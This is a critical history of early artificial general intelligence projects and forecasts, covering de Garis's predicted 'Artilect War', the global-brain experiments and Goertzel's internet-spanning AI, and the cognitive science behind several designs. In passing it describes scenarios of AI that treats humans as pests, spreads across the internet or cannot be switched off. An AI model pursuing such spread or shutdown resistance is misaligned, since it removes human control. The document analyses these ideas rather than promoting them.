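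He and Korkin ended their 2001 article with a short version of his forecast, and de Garis gave a longer one in *The Artilect War*, a paper from about 2008. He expected people to divide over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution and a kind of religion for scientists. "Terrans" would want to stop them because an artilect might come to see humans as pests. The later paper adds "Cyborgs", who would turn themselves into artilects by adding parts to their brains. Terrans would count them as enemies too.

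De Garis predicted that the Terrans would have to attack before anyone finished an artilect, because they could no longer win once artilects existed. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the whole human species. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves in advance. Both sides would have late twenty-first-century weapons, and de Garis expected billions of deaths, or "gigadeath".

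De Garis based his prediction of war partly on his own method of evolving brains. He thought artilects would be so complex that people would have to evolve them, and that nobody could then predict what they would do. So the Terrans could never get the assurance they wanted.

### Does the argument work?

To estimate an artilect's power, de Garis started with the brain. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and 10 bits a second per connection, which gives 10^16 bits a second. A hand-held computer that stored one bit on each atom and switched it in a quadrillionth of a second could process about 10^40 bits a second, or a trillion trillion times as many. His claim that this "proves" artilects would have that much more mental capacity doesn't follow, since he wrote in the same paper that the supercomputers of the day were already close to the brain's processing rate but far from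 intelligent by human standards.

The weaker claim that machines could be much more intelligent than people would be enough for his argument. Good and Vinge had reached that conclusion without calculating what an asteroid-sized computer could do.

De Garis based the number of deaths on a graph of major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If deaths grew at a steady rate from Napoleon to 75 million in the early 1940s, they doubled about every 21 years. Continuing that curve to 2090 gives more than 9 billion, so his "billions" follows from the trend. But the trend rests on three wars, and the curve soon exceeds the world's population. It also estimates only how deadly a major war would be, and gives no reason to expect one over artilects.

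De Garis based his prediction of a war partly on votes he took at the end of his talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. He concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter. But people who come to a talk on artilects are an unusual sample, and a vote for one side doesn't show a willingness to kill for it. De Garis also said that most people he met were, like himself, torn between awe and horror. Such people seem more likely to accept a compromise than to start a war of extermination.

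The weakest step in de Garis's argument is from disagreement to a first strike. Terrans could try laws, inspections or treaties before killing anyone. De Garis answered that industry would be making too much money from artificial brains to stop, and that neither China nor the United States could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. Vinge had made a similar point about bans. But de Garis also expected a world government by about the middle of the century, which would remove much of the military rivalry he thought would make a ban impossible. In his story the Terrans seize this government in a coup and use it to kill their opponents, but he doesn't explain why they couldn't use it to close the laboratories.

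His argument is better as a warning about incentives than as a prediction. If one group believes that a technology might kill everyone and can't be stopped after a certain date, that group has a reason to use force before then, and its opponents have a reason to prepare. This doesn't make war likely, but it could make both sides more dangerous as the technology improves, even if neither wants to fight.

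Goertzel found the forecast much less convincing than the hardware. He doubted there would be another world war, and thought that if one came it would be about religion, money and national pride. He agreed, however, that supporters and opponents of AI would argue for much of the century. De Garis also debated the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who took the optimistic side, in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*.

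### Why did he keep building?

Goertzel called de Garis a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" because he worked on the technology that he said might destroy the world. De Garis accepted the charge, saying "I feel I am part of the problem." He thought that helping to found the field obliged him to warn the public about it. He and Korkin compared brain builders to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, whom most people thought crazy for predicting that a single bomb could wipe out a city.

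This explains why he spoke up, but he could have raised the alarm without building anything. His other reasons had more to do with ambition. He had dreamed of building artificial brains for years, and he wrote that some brain builders would carry on despite the danger because of "the magnificence of their goal". He could also tell himself that the danger was remote. On the Discovery Channel in 2000, he said that he would die peacefully in his bed but feared for his grandchildren.

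De Garis never settled the question, and he kept building. By August 2002 he was an associate professor in Utah, looking for money for a second machine. He and his assistants had learned to program the chips themselves so that nobody else could switch the new machine off. Around 2008 he was at Xiamen University in China, starting a four-year, 3 million yuan project to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules.

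## Could a superintelligence emerge from the internet?

Advocates of a "global brain" thought that its parts already existed, as people and their computers, and that the internet was now connecting them. De Garis, by contrast, had to evolve the parts of his artificial brain before he could connect them. One of Vinge's routes to the Singularity was that computer networks and their users might together "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. But people used "global brain" for three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

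The oldest claim is that society already works like an organism. Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, traced the comparison to the ancient Greeks in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000). In the modern version, industry digests raw materials as a body digests food, and communication networks act as nerves. The comparison may be illuminating, but it doesn't predict that anything new will happen.

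A more practical claim is that engineers could make the World Wide Web learn from the people who use it. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen tested this on a small scale in 1995.

The boldest claim is that a mind with its own goals could arise on the network. Goertzel expected the internet to grow within a couple of decades into a "largely autonomous" intelligent system. Bill Hibbard, in *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, predicted that intelligent, conscious machines would "evolve naturally" in the internet's servers. Bollen and Heylighen's results can't settle whether such a mind could arise, because a web could learn which pages belong together without having goals.

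### Links that learn

In the mid-1990s, a web page had only the links its author gave it. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, called the web "mostly labyrinthine", because no author could know what millions of other pages contained. They wanted links to change with use, much as the connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active in close succession.

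Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, gave each link a number for its strength and used three rules to change it:

- Direct use: when a reader goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- The reverse link: the same click adds 0.3 to the link from B to A.
- The shortcut: when a reader goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.

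The values 0.5 and 0.3 were largely arbitrary. The reverse and shortcut rules generate candidate links, and which of these then rise depends on direct use.

Suppose a page about Brussels links to one about trams, which links to a timetable. All link strengths start at zero, and a page displays a learned link once its strength reaches 1. Two readers go from Brussels to trams to the timetable. A third then sees a direct link to the timetable on the Brussels page and takes it.

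| Link | After the first reader | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels → trams | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Trams → timetable | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brussels → timetable | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Trams → Brussels | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Timetable → trams | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Timetable → Brussels | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

No author wrote the shortcut, and no part of the system stores the meaning of "tram". If the third reader continues from the timetable to a page about fares, the link from Brussels to fares gains 0.5. A long path can shrink to a single click in this way, although each rule uses only the last two steps. Some shortcuts will be useless. A path from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" strengthens the link from "cat" to "cheese", but if readers ignore that link, other links overtake it.

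### The experiments with nouns

Bollen and Heylighen ran their experiment twice, for a few weeks each time, according to Principia Cybernetica Web. They built a network from 150 of the most common English nouns. Each page showed one noun and a list of the ten nouns with the strongest links from it, and visitors had to click on the listed noun they associated most closely with the first. The link strengths began as small random numbers. In each run, more than 600 people made about ten clicks each, for a total of some 6,000.

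The page for "mind" started with a random list of ten words that included "table", "party" and "wife". After 600 clicks across the whole network, none of those ten words was left, and "thought" and "idea" had reached the top. After 4,200 clicks, the first five words were "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education".

The words also formed groups that nobody had programmed. Bollen and Heylighen found nine clusters at the end of the second run, including one for time ("century", "day", "evening") and one for control ("authority", "power", "influence"). A few words seemed out of place, such as "side" among the words for thinking.

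In the first run, which didn't use the reverse rule, almost every path ended in the same cluster of closely linked words. Words outside it got few visits, so their lists stayed poor. In the second run, the reverse rule created links leading back out of popular clusters, and more words developed good lists. For at least 6 of the 20 strongest links in that run, the bonuses for reverse links and shortcuts came before anyone used the link directly.

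A link in such a network could easily have become strong by luck. People tend to click on what they see first, and only about one in four asked for words beyond the first ten, so a link that began near the top might have stayed there. Bollen and Heylighen compared the clusters from the two runs, which had started from different random strengths, and found an overlap of 76 per cent. The overlap is encouraging, but they had only two runs to compare, had added a rule before the second, and didn't consider the result conclusive.

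The method might not work on real web pages. The visitors were told to choose the closest word, so their clicks answered a clear question, but a reader on the web may be bored, lost or misled by a promising title. Bollen and Heylighen suggested counting a click only if the reader stayed on the page or followed another link from it.

Clicks are also poor evidence of truth. *Francis Heylighen*, a profile on Goertzel's website, describes the hope behind these systems as adding everyone's opinions together, so that the bad ones cancel out and the good ones reinforce each other. This works only if people make different mistakes, because if most readers share a misconception, their clicks will strengthen it.

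Bollen and Heylighen had an answer to the complaint that popular views would crowd out unusual ones. Their method would add links without removing the author's own, and a specialised page's readers would influence the links on it.

Extending the method to the whole web was also a technical problem. A single computer held all 150 nouns, but the web's pages were on servers all over the world. The reverse rule needed only the page a reader had just come from, which a server could already identify. The shortcut rule also needed the page before that one, so everyone would have had to adopt a new standard.

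### From a learning web to a thinking one

Heylighen and Bollen saw learning as an early stage. They expected the web to go on to "thinking", by which they meant combining ideas that were not directly linked.

In their example, a man's dog keeps licking the mirror, and he wants to know whether the dog is ill. No page mentions dogs licking mirrors, but one discusses animals that touch glass. A search program activates "dog", "licking" and "mirror", and the activation spreads along links to "animal", "touching" and "glass". If each starting word gets 1 unit and every link passes on half, "animal", "touching" and "glass" get 0.5 each. A page linked to all three then gets 0.75, while a page linked only to "animal" gets 0.25. The program therefore finds the right page even though that page contains none of the man's words.

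Webmind's engine spread activation in a similar way and had trouble answering a simple question about who had a book. Spreading activation can find material related to a problem, but it doesn't draw conclusions from that material.

At the next stage, "metarationality", the web would form new concepts and rules and so change how it thinks. It might notice that most mirror-licking dogs in its records had the same nervous disease, and conclude that the licking was a symptom. If it found a gap or contradiction in its knowledge, it would ask the person most likely to know the answer. Heylighen and Bollen listed several existing techniques for discovering rules in data but acknowledged that nobody had integrated them. They still needed a general model of how new models arise and had only suggestions for how to start developing one.

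They still believed their approach avoided AI's main obstacles. Millions of users would supply the common-sense knowledge that Cyc's staff were entering by hand, and nobody would have to write it as precise formal rules. This would solve the problem of collecting knowledge, but it wouldn't explain how a machine could understand a page well enough to notice that it contradicted another.

### The Brussels group

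Heylighen developed these ideas within the Principia Cybernetica project, an attempt to build a philosophical system collaboratively over computer networks. In *Principia Cybernetica Information Server*, Heylighen (1994) announced the project's web server and said the project would tackle "age-old philosophical questions" using cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Valentin Turchin, a contributor to the project, supplied the idea of a "metasystem transition", in which separate systems combine into a larger one with a new level of control. Single cells did this when they formed animals, and Heylighen thought people and computers might be doing it now.

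In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a small association of people who had published on the subject. It mainly ran a mailing list, which it later opened to selected outsiders. In July 2001 it held a three-day workshop in Brussels for at most 30 people. According to the group's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), one aim of the workshop was to agree on what "the Global Brain" meant.

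Most of the talks were theoretical, but Craig Kaplan, the head of a Californian company, described a system that combined many people's opinions to choose shares. In the abstracts that the Global Brain Group (2001) collected, Kaplan reported that the system beat the NASDAQ index by 12.4 per cent and the Dow Jones by 2.25 per cent. It did better when more people took part, which is consistent with the idea of collective intelligence. But the test lasted only eleven trading days, and Kaplan called for a longer one.

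Heylighen's global brain would include people. He wrote in the FAQ that AI researchers wanted an independent intelligent system, whereas he wanted to amplify the intelligence people already had. The global brain would have no goals of its own. Like a market, it would respond to what its members wanted, and it would cease to exist if they stopped using it.

Heylighen weakened his case for that last safeguard by also arguing that anyone who stayed out of the global brain would fall so far behind that they would have to join. If he was right, people would be free to leave but would be at a great disadvantage if they did. He conceded that markets produce booms, busts and pollution that nobody wants, and he expected the global brain to need regulation too.

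### Goertzel's designed mind

Goertzel used much of the same language, but he planned to build a general AI and then let it spread through the network. His workshop talk was titled "The Webmind AI Engine as the Cortex of the Global Brain".

The internet suited this plan partly because it offered cheap hardware. Goertzel and Goertzel, in *Webmind's Digital Environment*, describe how Ben Goertzel first considered biological computers and supercomputers, then saw networks of ordinary PCs overtaking multimillion-dollar machines. Each PC did one thing at a time, but a network could do many at once and exchange the results, as groups of brain cells do.

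Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the finished engine would also read all the data on the internet, help reorganise it for human use, and post its own discoveries. They expected whichever company owned the internet's intelligence to own the largest share of the internet economy. *creating internet intelligence*, organism.earth's page of extracts from Goertzel's book on the subject, describes the result as an AI system spanning tens of thousands of company networks and tens of millions of home computers. Goertzel expected this system to eventually draw in most people and make the human race "as we know it" obsolete.

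In Heylighen's version, the intelligence comes from many people's choices. He later told Goertzel, in an interview published by IEET, that the global brain was far too complex for any designer to specify fully. In Goertzel's version, programmers supply the initial intelligence, and the internet gives it knowledge and room to grow. Whether this was feasible therefore depended on the AI Engine, and Webmind had closed three months before the workshop with an engine too slow to be taught. Even Goertzel's colleague Stephan Bugaj, who also spoke in Brussels, expected the global brain's first phase to consist of "augmented humans" with better software, not smart machines.

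### Why would a network become a mind?

Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University gave the workshop's strongest argument against spontaneous emergence. Brains evolved because animals with better brains left more offspring. Evolution needs a population of things that copy themselves with variations and compete, and there is only one internet. Parts of it might compete and evolve, but they would adapt for their own benefit, even if that did some harm to the whole.

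Joël de Rosnay, a French science writer and forecaster, thought the internet was already evolving, because useful links and sites survived while others disappeared. Bollen and Heylighen's experiment with nouns shows that this kind of selection can work. But it selects links that readers like, and nothing rewards the network as a whole for acting like a mind. Edmonds also expected deliberate attempts to make the whole internet intelligent to fail. His argument supports this prediction less well, since designers can choose and test features without waiting for evolution.

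Goertzel's own research suggests that competition alone isn't enough either. With Yuri Macklakov and Vladimir Red'ko, he simulated the evolution of software agents on an internet-like network. The agents could communicate in three ways, learn with neural networks and exchange information with friends, but they didn't use these abilities. When food was plentiful, they evolved the simplest strategy that worked, spending 80 per cent of their time mating and 20 per cent solving tasks to earn food. This was one early simulation, but it shows that agents capable of intelligent behaviour won't necessarily evolve it unless their environment rewards it.

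De Rosnay hoped that a new property would appear once the network had enough connections. He borrowed a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which someone ties buttons together at random with threads. When there is about half a thread per button, most of the small clusters suddenly join into a giant one. De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links, and suggested that a similar transition might produce a "new form of macrolife". But he estimated that sites already had 50 links each, a hundred times Kauffman's threshold. The model explains why a network becomes connected, but not why a connected network should begin to think.

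People might also be too slow and too poorly connected to serve as the nerve cells of such a superintelligence. Hibbard pointed out that in mammals from mice to whales, a signal crosses only about 2.6 connections on average to get from one nerve cell to another, because larger brains have more connections per cell. A person can know only about 200 others well, so three steps would reach at most 200³, or 8 million people, and reaching everyone alive in 2001 would take five. Hibbard concluded that machines would have to be the largest nodes. Heylighen and Bollen admitted that typing queries was slow and awkward compared with thinking, and hoped that speech recognition and eventually brain implants would help. Faster interfaces would speed up each exchange, but people still couldn't keep up with thousands of close contacts.

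Even a fast network might have no goals. Heylighen and Bollen knew that their "super-brain" could pool its users' knowledge without reconciling their conflicting interests. They replied that knowledge, unlike land or oil, doesn't run out when people share it, so everyone gains by contributing. This explains why people might share information, but not how they would come to want the same things. Heylighen and Bollen found the obstacles so great that they declined to make predictions. A designed AI would avoid the problem of missing goals, because its programmers could supply them.

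Heylighen recognised that comparing the network to a brain was not enough. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, he complained that no earlier proposal he had read, including Goertzel's, was very clear about how the network would learn, think or solve problems. He and Bollen had a working mechanism for learning and a plausible one for searching, but none for giving the network goals.

### Is a learning web a seed AI?

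Bollen and Heylighen's network got better with use, but its rules stayed the same. After 6,000 clicks it was still adding the same increments of 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and it had no way to discover whether another value, such as 0.4, would work better. Yudkowsky would call this weak self-improvement. People could use a better web to invent better rules, but the improvement would then be their work, just as it would be if they had used a library.

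Only a "metarational" web would come close to a seed AI. In the FAQ, Heylighen compared the Singularity to a global brain that becomes intelligent enough to improve its own thinking. He also wrote that the algorithms for making the web more intelligent could not monitor themselves, and that anyone who added this ability would have to make sure the system didn't develop in unwanted ways. Goertzel's internet-wide mind belongs with seed AI because his engine was supposed to learn to rewrite its own source code, but it would have run on the internet rather than emerged from it.

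Learned links later became very useful without becoming a mind. Heylighen noted in 2000 that Amazon already recommended books based on what the same customers had bought, which he saw as a simpler version of his own method. He thought a central database of everyone's browsing would be a short-term solution at best, because it was poorly suited to a self-organising network. But a company could start one without waiting for the rest of the web to agree on a standard, and the large search engines and online shops still work that way. The company that owns the database also decides what counts as success, such as a sale or another minute of viewing. The links therefore serve the company's goals as well as the users', which Heylighen only partly anticipated in his comparison with a market.

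More recent versions of the global brain idea start with AI. Schneider (2024) imagines "hyperintelligent" systems that operate across the internet and turn the people who connect to them into nodes. This is closer to Goertzel's plan than to Heylighen's, because the intelligence has to exist before the network can spread it.

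## Which cognitive science did the designs rest on?

The designers took their theories of how minds work from very different sources. Yudkowsky used evolutionary biology and experimental psychology. Goertzel combined philosophy with the study of complex systems. Peter Voss drew on Ayn Rand's theory of concepts, and de Garis borrowed very little except the way nerve cells grow.

### Five genes for an eye

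Yudkowsky based the first part of his 2002 paper on Tooby and Cosmides, who stressed that evolution builds complicated organs out of many genes that depend on one another. As an example, Yudkowsky imagined five separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each occurs in 20 per cent of a population, independently of the others, the share of individuals with a complete eye is

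0.2^5 = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125.

If the five genes needed for a complete eye were each rare, a sixth gene that improved complete eyes would almost never help, so natural selection couldn't favour it. If 99 per cent of the population had each of the five genes, about 95 per cent would have a complete eye, and the sixth gene would nearly always help. An organ that depends on several genes therefore has to be almost universal in a species before evolution can build on it.

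Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study the mental machinery that all people share and an amoeba lacks, and ignore what makes one person cleverer than another. People notice those differences because they compete over them.

The sum supports that advice, but Yudkowsky had much more need to show that intelligence has many interdependent parts. The sum doesn't show this, because a single simple mechanism could be universal too. As evidence for many parts, he cited the cortex, which has 52 distinct areas on each side of the brain, and Cosmides and Tooby's remark that evolution has no special tendency to build on simple, general principles.

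Yudkowsky didn't want an AI's development to repeat human evolution. Because evolution can't plan, human ancestors acquired a lot of complicated machinery before any of it added up to general intelligence. He expected programmers, who can plan, to build crude versions of all the parts first. The result would be a complete but "imbecilic" mind that could help with its own development.

### Physics envy

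Yudkowsky called the search for one simple process that explains all of intelligence "physics envy." Physicists win Nobel Prizes for discovering a simple layer beneath complicated events. AI programmers already know their bottom layer, ones and zeroes, but it helps them about as much as atomic theory helps someone build a bicycle. He thought researchers had spent most of AI's first fifty years on such searches, picking one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and leaving out nearly everything else. He thought this was also why hardly anyone had reused Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics, since researchers treated the program as a failed hypothesis rather than a potentially useful tool.

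There was a serious opposing case that the brain might consist largely of one powerful learning method applied to different inputs. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported on ferrets whose eye nerves they had rerouted, soon after birth, to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. This was compatible with Yudkowsky's theory, because he thought genes supplied only an initial pattern and a procedure for wiring it up, and experience did the rest. But if the input determines so much of the specialisation, programmers may not need to design it.

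He called neural networks and evolutionary algorithms "generically" intelligent, meaning that people could train them on many different problems, but he denied that this amounted to general intelligence. He added that small improvements had to lead to a solution within the available computing power, a condition that became easier to meet as computers got faster. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in the essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding into programs, and that general methods with more computing power had then overtaken those programs.

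Large language models are strong evidence for Sutton's view. Much of their ability comes from training one kind of network to predict text, and nobody designed a separate module for translation or programming. Yet the trained networks are very complex. A mind can be as complex as Yudkowsky believed even if a fairly simple method produces it, and he didn't clearly separate the complexity of the mind from that of the method when he attacked physics envy.

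### What is a concept made of?

Yudkowsky relied on several cognitive scientists for his theory of concepts. Stevan Harnad had described the "symbol grounding problem", the question of how a program's symbols get their meaning. A program that defines each symbol only by other symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Some researchers responded by connecting an existing web of symbols to sensors. Yudkowsky thought they were starting too late, and followed Douglas Hofstadter in asking what symbols are made of. Yudkowsky's answer was the kernel, the stored pattern at the core of each concept.

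Hofstadter's group also supplied a search method, the "parallel terraced scan", in which a program makes quick checks on many possibilities and spends more effort only on those that look promising. Yudkowsky suggested using it to find which stored concepts fit the current mental image, a task he thought might use more computing power than any other part of the AI.

Yudkowsky took from Eleanor Rosch the finding that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. George Lakoff had argued that many everyday categories have no set of features shared by all their members and by nothing else. Yudkowsky's kernel for "red" fits both ideas, because an object's colour can be nearer to or further from the kernel's central colour, with no sharp boundary.

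The design matches the psychology here, but the match is easy to achieve, because any statistical program that groups similar items can rate them by their distance from the group's centre. Rosch's and Lakoff's work is evidence against AI systems that rely on strict definitions, but it gives little reason to prefer Yudkowsky's design to the many others that don't rely on them.

### Goertzel's network of patterns

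In an early book, Goertzel complained that scientific psychology had made "disappointingly little progress" on the general nature of the mind. He turned to complex systems theory, which studies how order arises among many interacting parts, and to the American philosopher Charles Peirce. Peirce had written that there is "but one law of mind": ideas spread to related ideas, becoming less intense but more general. Peirce also saw the universe as made of habits, which are close to what Goertzel called patterns.

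Goertzel (1997), in *The Psynet Model*, explained how anything in his model could last when its agents constantly changed. Suppose agents A and B together produce C, B and C produce A, and A and C produce B. Each agent soon dies out, but the other two keep replacing it, so the group survives. Goertzel believed that thoughts, feelings and beliefs were groups of this kind. A belief may last because it is useful or because it belongs to a set of beliefs that support one another. He thought many irrational beliefs survived mainly through this mutual support, though a sensible new theory might also need it for a while.

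He argued that in a working mind these groups organise themselves into a "dual network", which is both a hierarchy and a web of associations. As evidence for the hierarchy, he noted that the visual system combines lines into shapes and shapes into scenes, and that a plan to throw a ball turns into commands to particular muscles. As evidence for the web, he noted that human memory is full of associations. But his central claim was that one network does both jobs, and that such a network is necessary and sufficient for a mind. This evidence doesn't test that claim, because it would fit a brain with separate systems for perception and memory equally well.

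Goertzel also used the psynet model to explain why minds reason. A mind with limited memory may remember that birds fly but forget the birds it saw. If it remembered seeing a bird fall, it could use that memory to conclude that birds can fall. Without the memory, it has to infer this from the facts that birds fly and that flying things can fall. This explains why Webmind needed both a reasoning process and a way to discard unimportant nodes.

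Much of the rest of the model was too loose to guide a programmer. In the Webmind white paper, Goertzel compared the engine's nodes to groups of nerve cells in Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain, but added that a builder could also make nodes out of small programs or polynomials, so the model excluded very little. The engine still needed many specialised types of node, so Peirce's single law did little to simplify it, although relying on such a law sounds like physics envy.

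### Voss's concepts and de Garis's neurons

Voss thought general intelligence depended on learning concepts from the senses. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), he listed Rand and the philosopher David Kelley among his sources, and the version printed in 2007 names Rand's book as *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology*. Rand held that people form a concept by noticing that things share a characteristic and ignoring the exact amount of it. For example, tables differ in height, but a child can group them by ignoring their exact heights.

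Voss's program did something similar with numbers. It stored each experience as a list of measured features, with a tolerance for how far another experience could differ and still match. It merged patterns that fell within the tolerance and deleted those that proved unimportant. The philosopher Paul Churchland strongly influenced this way of representing experience. The program's network could also grow to suit its data, an idea Voss took from a learning method called Growing Neural Gas.

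Voss's pattern with a tolerance is very close to Yudkowsky's kernel with a centre and a spread. But Yudkowsky thought an AI would also need other methods for concepts such as "five". Voss claimed that pattern learning and a few other basic abilities, such as learning actions and pursuing goals, were enough, and that language and logic were elaborations of them. He admitted that this was controversial.

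Voss argued that people differ only modestly in their genes from other higher animals and separated from them recently. Yudkowsky also believed that human intelligence was recent, but concluded that it depends on a vast amount of older machinery. Both can be right, since a small final change could build on that machinery. In that case, most of the work is in reaching the level of an ape, which Voss called the core challenge.

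Voss also thought a first AI could manage with very limited senses and movement, citing Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking. They are weak examples, because Keller had a rich sense of touch and Hawking was already an adult when he became paralysed. Voss continued to emphasise concepts in later work, and The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss* lists a white paper he co-wrote called "Concepts Is All You Need".

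De Garis's modules grew like nerve cells, but he had no comparable theory of memory, concepts or reasoning. Goertzel compared de Garis's CAM-Brain Machine to the Connection Machine, an earlier parallel computer whose makers had also put most of their effort into hardware. Yudkowsky similarly criticized neural networks advertised as having the human brain's "parallel architecture", and said an earthworm's brain was a fairer comparison.

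### Does the mind use pictures?

In Yudkowsky's theory, thinking consists largely of changing mental images, so he had to take a side in a long dispute in psychology. Zenon Pylyshyn believed that mental images are abstract descriptions, more like sentences in an inner code, even though they feel like pictures. Stephen Kosslyn believed that the brain represents them as pictures, using some of the same areas it uses to see. Yudkowsky sided with Kosslyn, partly because brain scans had shown activity in the primary visual cortex when people imagined things. Pylyshyn objected that activity in a visual area doesn't show that the mind uses it as a picture.

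In 2015 Joel Pearson and Kosslyn declared the debate over, arguing that at least some mental images are picture-like. But in 2021 Alfredo Spagna and colleagues pooled many scanning studies and found no reliable activity in the early visual areas during imagery. Many people with aphantasia, who report that they can't form visual images at will, also do about as well as other people on tests of visual memory and reasoning.

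People with aphantasia can't form conscious mental images, so it is hard to maintain that general intelligence needs them. Yudkowsky could answer that these people still use a sense of space, or images they aren't aware of. And programmers can give an AI a picture-like model of a billiard table whatever human brains do. If Pylyshyn was right, Yudkowsky would lose his evidence that one general intelligence already uses such models, but the design could still succeed.

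### Fodor and the modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception depends on modules, which work automatically and have little access to a person's other beliefs. Cosmides and Tooby extended the idea to reasoning, proposing many specialised mechanisms, such as one for detecting cheats. Fodor rejected this extension in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He argued that almost anything a person knows might matter to a decision, and that a module can't consult all of it. He thought nobody knew how the mind finds what is relevant.

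Yudkowsky took his account of evolution from Cosmides and Tooby, but the mind he designed was closer to Fodor's model. Its specialised parts were mostly modalities for perception, and any concept could in principle contribute to a thought. The design therefore faced Fodor's problem of how a mind selects the relevant thoughts. Yudkowsky left this open, and the evolutionary psychology he drew on didn't help him solve it.

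The dispute was partly over the meaning of "modularity". In 2022 David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued that Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists had been describing the mind at different levels. Fodor's modules were sealed off from a person's beliefs, while the evolutionary psychologists meant parts with specialised functions. Pietraszewski and Wertz recommended that evolutionary psychologists stop using the word. On their reading, evidence for specialised parts is compatible with a mind that shares information freely, which is the kind of mind Yudkowsky wanted. The problem of relevance remains under either definition of a module.

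### Can human evidence confirm a machine's design?

None of these designers wanted to copy a brain. In *A Theory of Cortical Dynamics* (1997), Goertzel said the psynet model describes the mind and not the brain. Voss pointed out that building an aeroplane is much easier than working out how a bird flies and copying it. Yudkowsky called evolution a "useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

This freedom weakens the support that psychology could give the designs. Yudkowsky recognised that even if people do think with their visual system, evolution may have used it simply because it was already there, in which case an engineer could replace it with something better. He also rejected the argument that AI must need senses because programs without them had failed, since those programs also lacked other human traits, such as walking on two legs. To justify including a part, a designer has to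 know what it does for the rest of the mind.

Leaving a part out can be just as risky. Yudkowsky cited evidence that people also use the brain's face-recognition system to become expert at telling other similar things apart. An early AI might well need that ability, even if it seems not to need to recognise faces. Studies of people can reveal functions like this that a designer would otherwise miss.

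Introspection is a poorer guide. Yudkowsky noted that you can remember a birthday party, but you can't remember your hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, storing it. Yet he put deliberation, which people know as an inner voice, at the centre of his design and thought most thinking happened there. People can tell by introspection that they have an inner voice, but not how much of their thinking it does. If the voice mostly reports conclusions that other processes have reached, he organised his design around the wrong process.

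Only a working program could have settled such questions, and judging one required a way to measure progress. Early aeroplane builders could measure lift and see whether a machine left the ground, but Voss acknowledged that his field had no agreed test for even a low level of general intelligence.

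## Who believed at the time that these systems could be built?

Between 1998 and 2002, many technologists thought that somebody would eventually build a machine as intelligent as a person. It is much harder to find anyone outside the projects who thought Yudkowsky's seed AI, the Webmind engine or de Garis's brain would be that machine. Critics mostly argued about how fast AI would improve once it reached human level, and few examined a particular design. Most professional AI researchers seem to have said nothing about the designs.

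### Vinge's critics in 1998

The best record of informed opinion comes from Robin Hanson, the economist on the Extropians list. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson were among the 21 who did not. They may have disagreed, agreed or been busy, so their silence isn't evidence for either side.

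*Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Benford, Brin and colleagues, 1998) contains responses from 13 people who were mostly sympathetic to the subject but still disagreed widely. The novelist David Brin believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity" because he found the alternative too awful to accept. Bostrom's intuition was that researchers might need only a few years to produce superhuman AI once they had enough computing power, though he said there was no way to be sure. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superhuman AI would need money, have to wait for the results of experiments, and have to work with slow organisations. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

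Vinge remarked in his replies that most people he talked to doubted whether anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind. Hanson's commentators were unusual in taking that possibility for granted. They more often questioned Vinge's claim that people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity.

Vinge was less certain than his reputation suggested. During the list debate that followed, which Finney and colleagues recorded, he called it "really foolish" to bet but still ranked the possible outcomes. His first was a very sudden takeoff, starting from large numbers of small networked computers. His second was that there would be no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complex software.

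### Hanson's case against the runaway

Hanson also answered the argument for seed AI directly. Yudkowsky had told him that AI had progressed through a few big wins, such as Eurisko, Copycat and neural networks, in a "vast wasteland of useless failures", and that a seed AI would therefore advance in sudden jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, Yudkowsky should be able to write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. Since this was plainly false, Hanson concluded that progress depended on many small insights that take years to learn. He added that Lenat had drawn the same lesson from Eurisko.

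The argument about the page is incomplete. The laws of mechanics fit on a page, but an engineer who knows them still needs years of practice to design a good bridge. Lenat's opinion is better evidence, because he had built the program that Yudkowsky most admired and then turned to collecting small pieces of knowledge for Cyc.

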